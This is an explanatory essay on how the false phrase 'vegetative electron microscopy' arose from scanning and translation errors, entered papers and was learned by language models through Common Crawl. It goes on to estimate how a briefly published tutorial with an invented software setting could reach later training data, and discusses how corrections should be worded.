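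*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two separate accidents. In the 1950s, *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two articles in double columns. When they were later digitised, the software read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in their English captions and abstracts. Those look like translation errors, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

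Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had picked up the phrase “vegetative electron microscopy” by having them continue passages from the original papers, cut off before the phrase. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce it, but GPT-3 and later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, consistently did. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* adds that many companies train on this collection, which could explain why models from two developers share the error.

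These tests measured whether the models would complete a particular text, not how often a model would suggest vegetative electron microscopy to a biologist who asked how to photograph a cell. The newest models tested came out in 2024, so current ones may do better.

It is also unclear how many of the papers got the phrase from a language model. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, after GPT-3, and Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suspected that machine-written text had spread it. But most of the papers he found had authors from Iran, and the dot in the Farsi word could have caused a translation program to make the same mistake repeatedly, without a language model being involved.

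The corrections came slowly. In November 2022, a chemist writing under a pseudonym on the review site PubPeer pointed out the phrase in a Springer Nature paper (Retraction Watch, 2025). Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024 for this and other problems. Elsevier published another paper containing the phrase in February 2024 and was still defending it a year later. Its editor read the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper used the technique on cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier had issued a correction by April 2025.

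GPT-4o came out 18 months after the PubPeer comment and still completed the passages with the phrase. A comment on a specialist site, or a correction notice to one paper, adds very little text to a training set that still contains the scanned articles and the uncorrected papers. Nobody had fixed the scans' text in every copy, and developers had no reason to look for it.

### From a short-lived page to the next model

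Common Crawl is also where a quick deletion can fail to protect the next model. Suppose it visits a page once every *S* days, and the company's page is online for *L* days. If *L* is shorter than *S*, and the page could have gone up at any point between two visits, the chance that a visit falls in the period when it is online is

*L* / *S*

A page that is online for ten days, with a snapshot every 30 days, has a one in three chance of being online when Common Crawl visits. A page that stays up for 30 days or more is certain to be online for at least one visit. Common Crawl spreads each round over about two weeks, but it normally downloads a given page only once in that time, so the formula still roughly works. The main simplification is the assumption that Common Crawl visits every page. If, as assumed earlier, it picks up the tutorial in half of its snapshots and one page in ten passes a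 developer's filters, the chance that the tutorial ends up in the training data falls to 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/10, or one in 60.

Retrieval raises these odds by producing copies that the company doesn't control. The tutorial led to 0.08 new pages a week in the earlier example. Over the 27 searchable days of the slow removal, that makes 0.31 new pages on average, and a 27% chance of at least one if they appear independently at random. Suppose such a page stays online for months. It will then be there for a snapshot even if the tutorial wasn't, and the chance that some page with `retry_ceiling` is online for a visit goes up from one in three to

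1/3 + 2/3 × 0.27 ≈ 0.51

If the company gets the tutorial out of search within a day of deleting it, the tutorial is searchable for only 7 days, the chance of a copy is about 8%, and the total is about 0.38. A removal request to Google therefore gives some protection against the slower route, retraining, although Google's block has no effect on Common Crawl. Reworded copies tend to survive duplicate removal, so a later model could be trained on the option's name more than once.

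Developers could remove every page containing the name from the snapshots they already hold, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles that explain the mistake, including their own.

It's unclear how much the articles debunking `retry_ceiling` help. They have to print the name next to "Ferrywire", so a model may learn to associate the two without learning that `retry_ceiling` doesn't exist. A search snippet can also cut off a sentence before the words "does not exist".

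If the company catches the error before copies appear, deleting the tutorial without comment is probably better, because a search for the invented name will then find nothing again. Once copies are circulating, saying nothing leaves them as the only pages that match the name. A short entry in the Ferrywire manual would then do more good, ideally one that says in a single sentence that the invented setting doesn't exist and names the real one, so that a search snippet or training filter is unlikely to separate the two.
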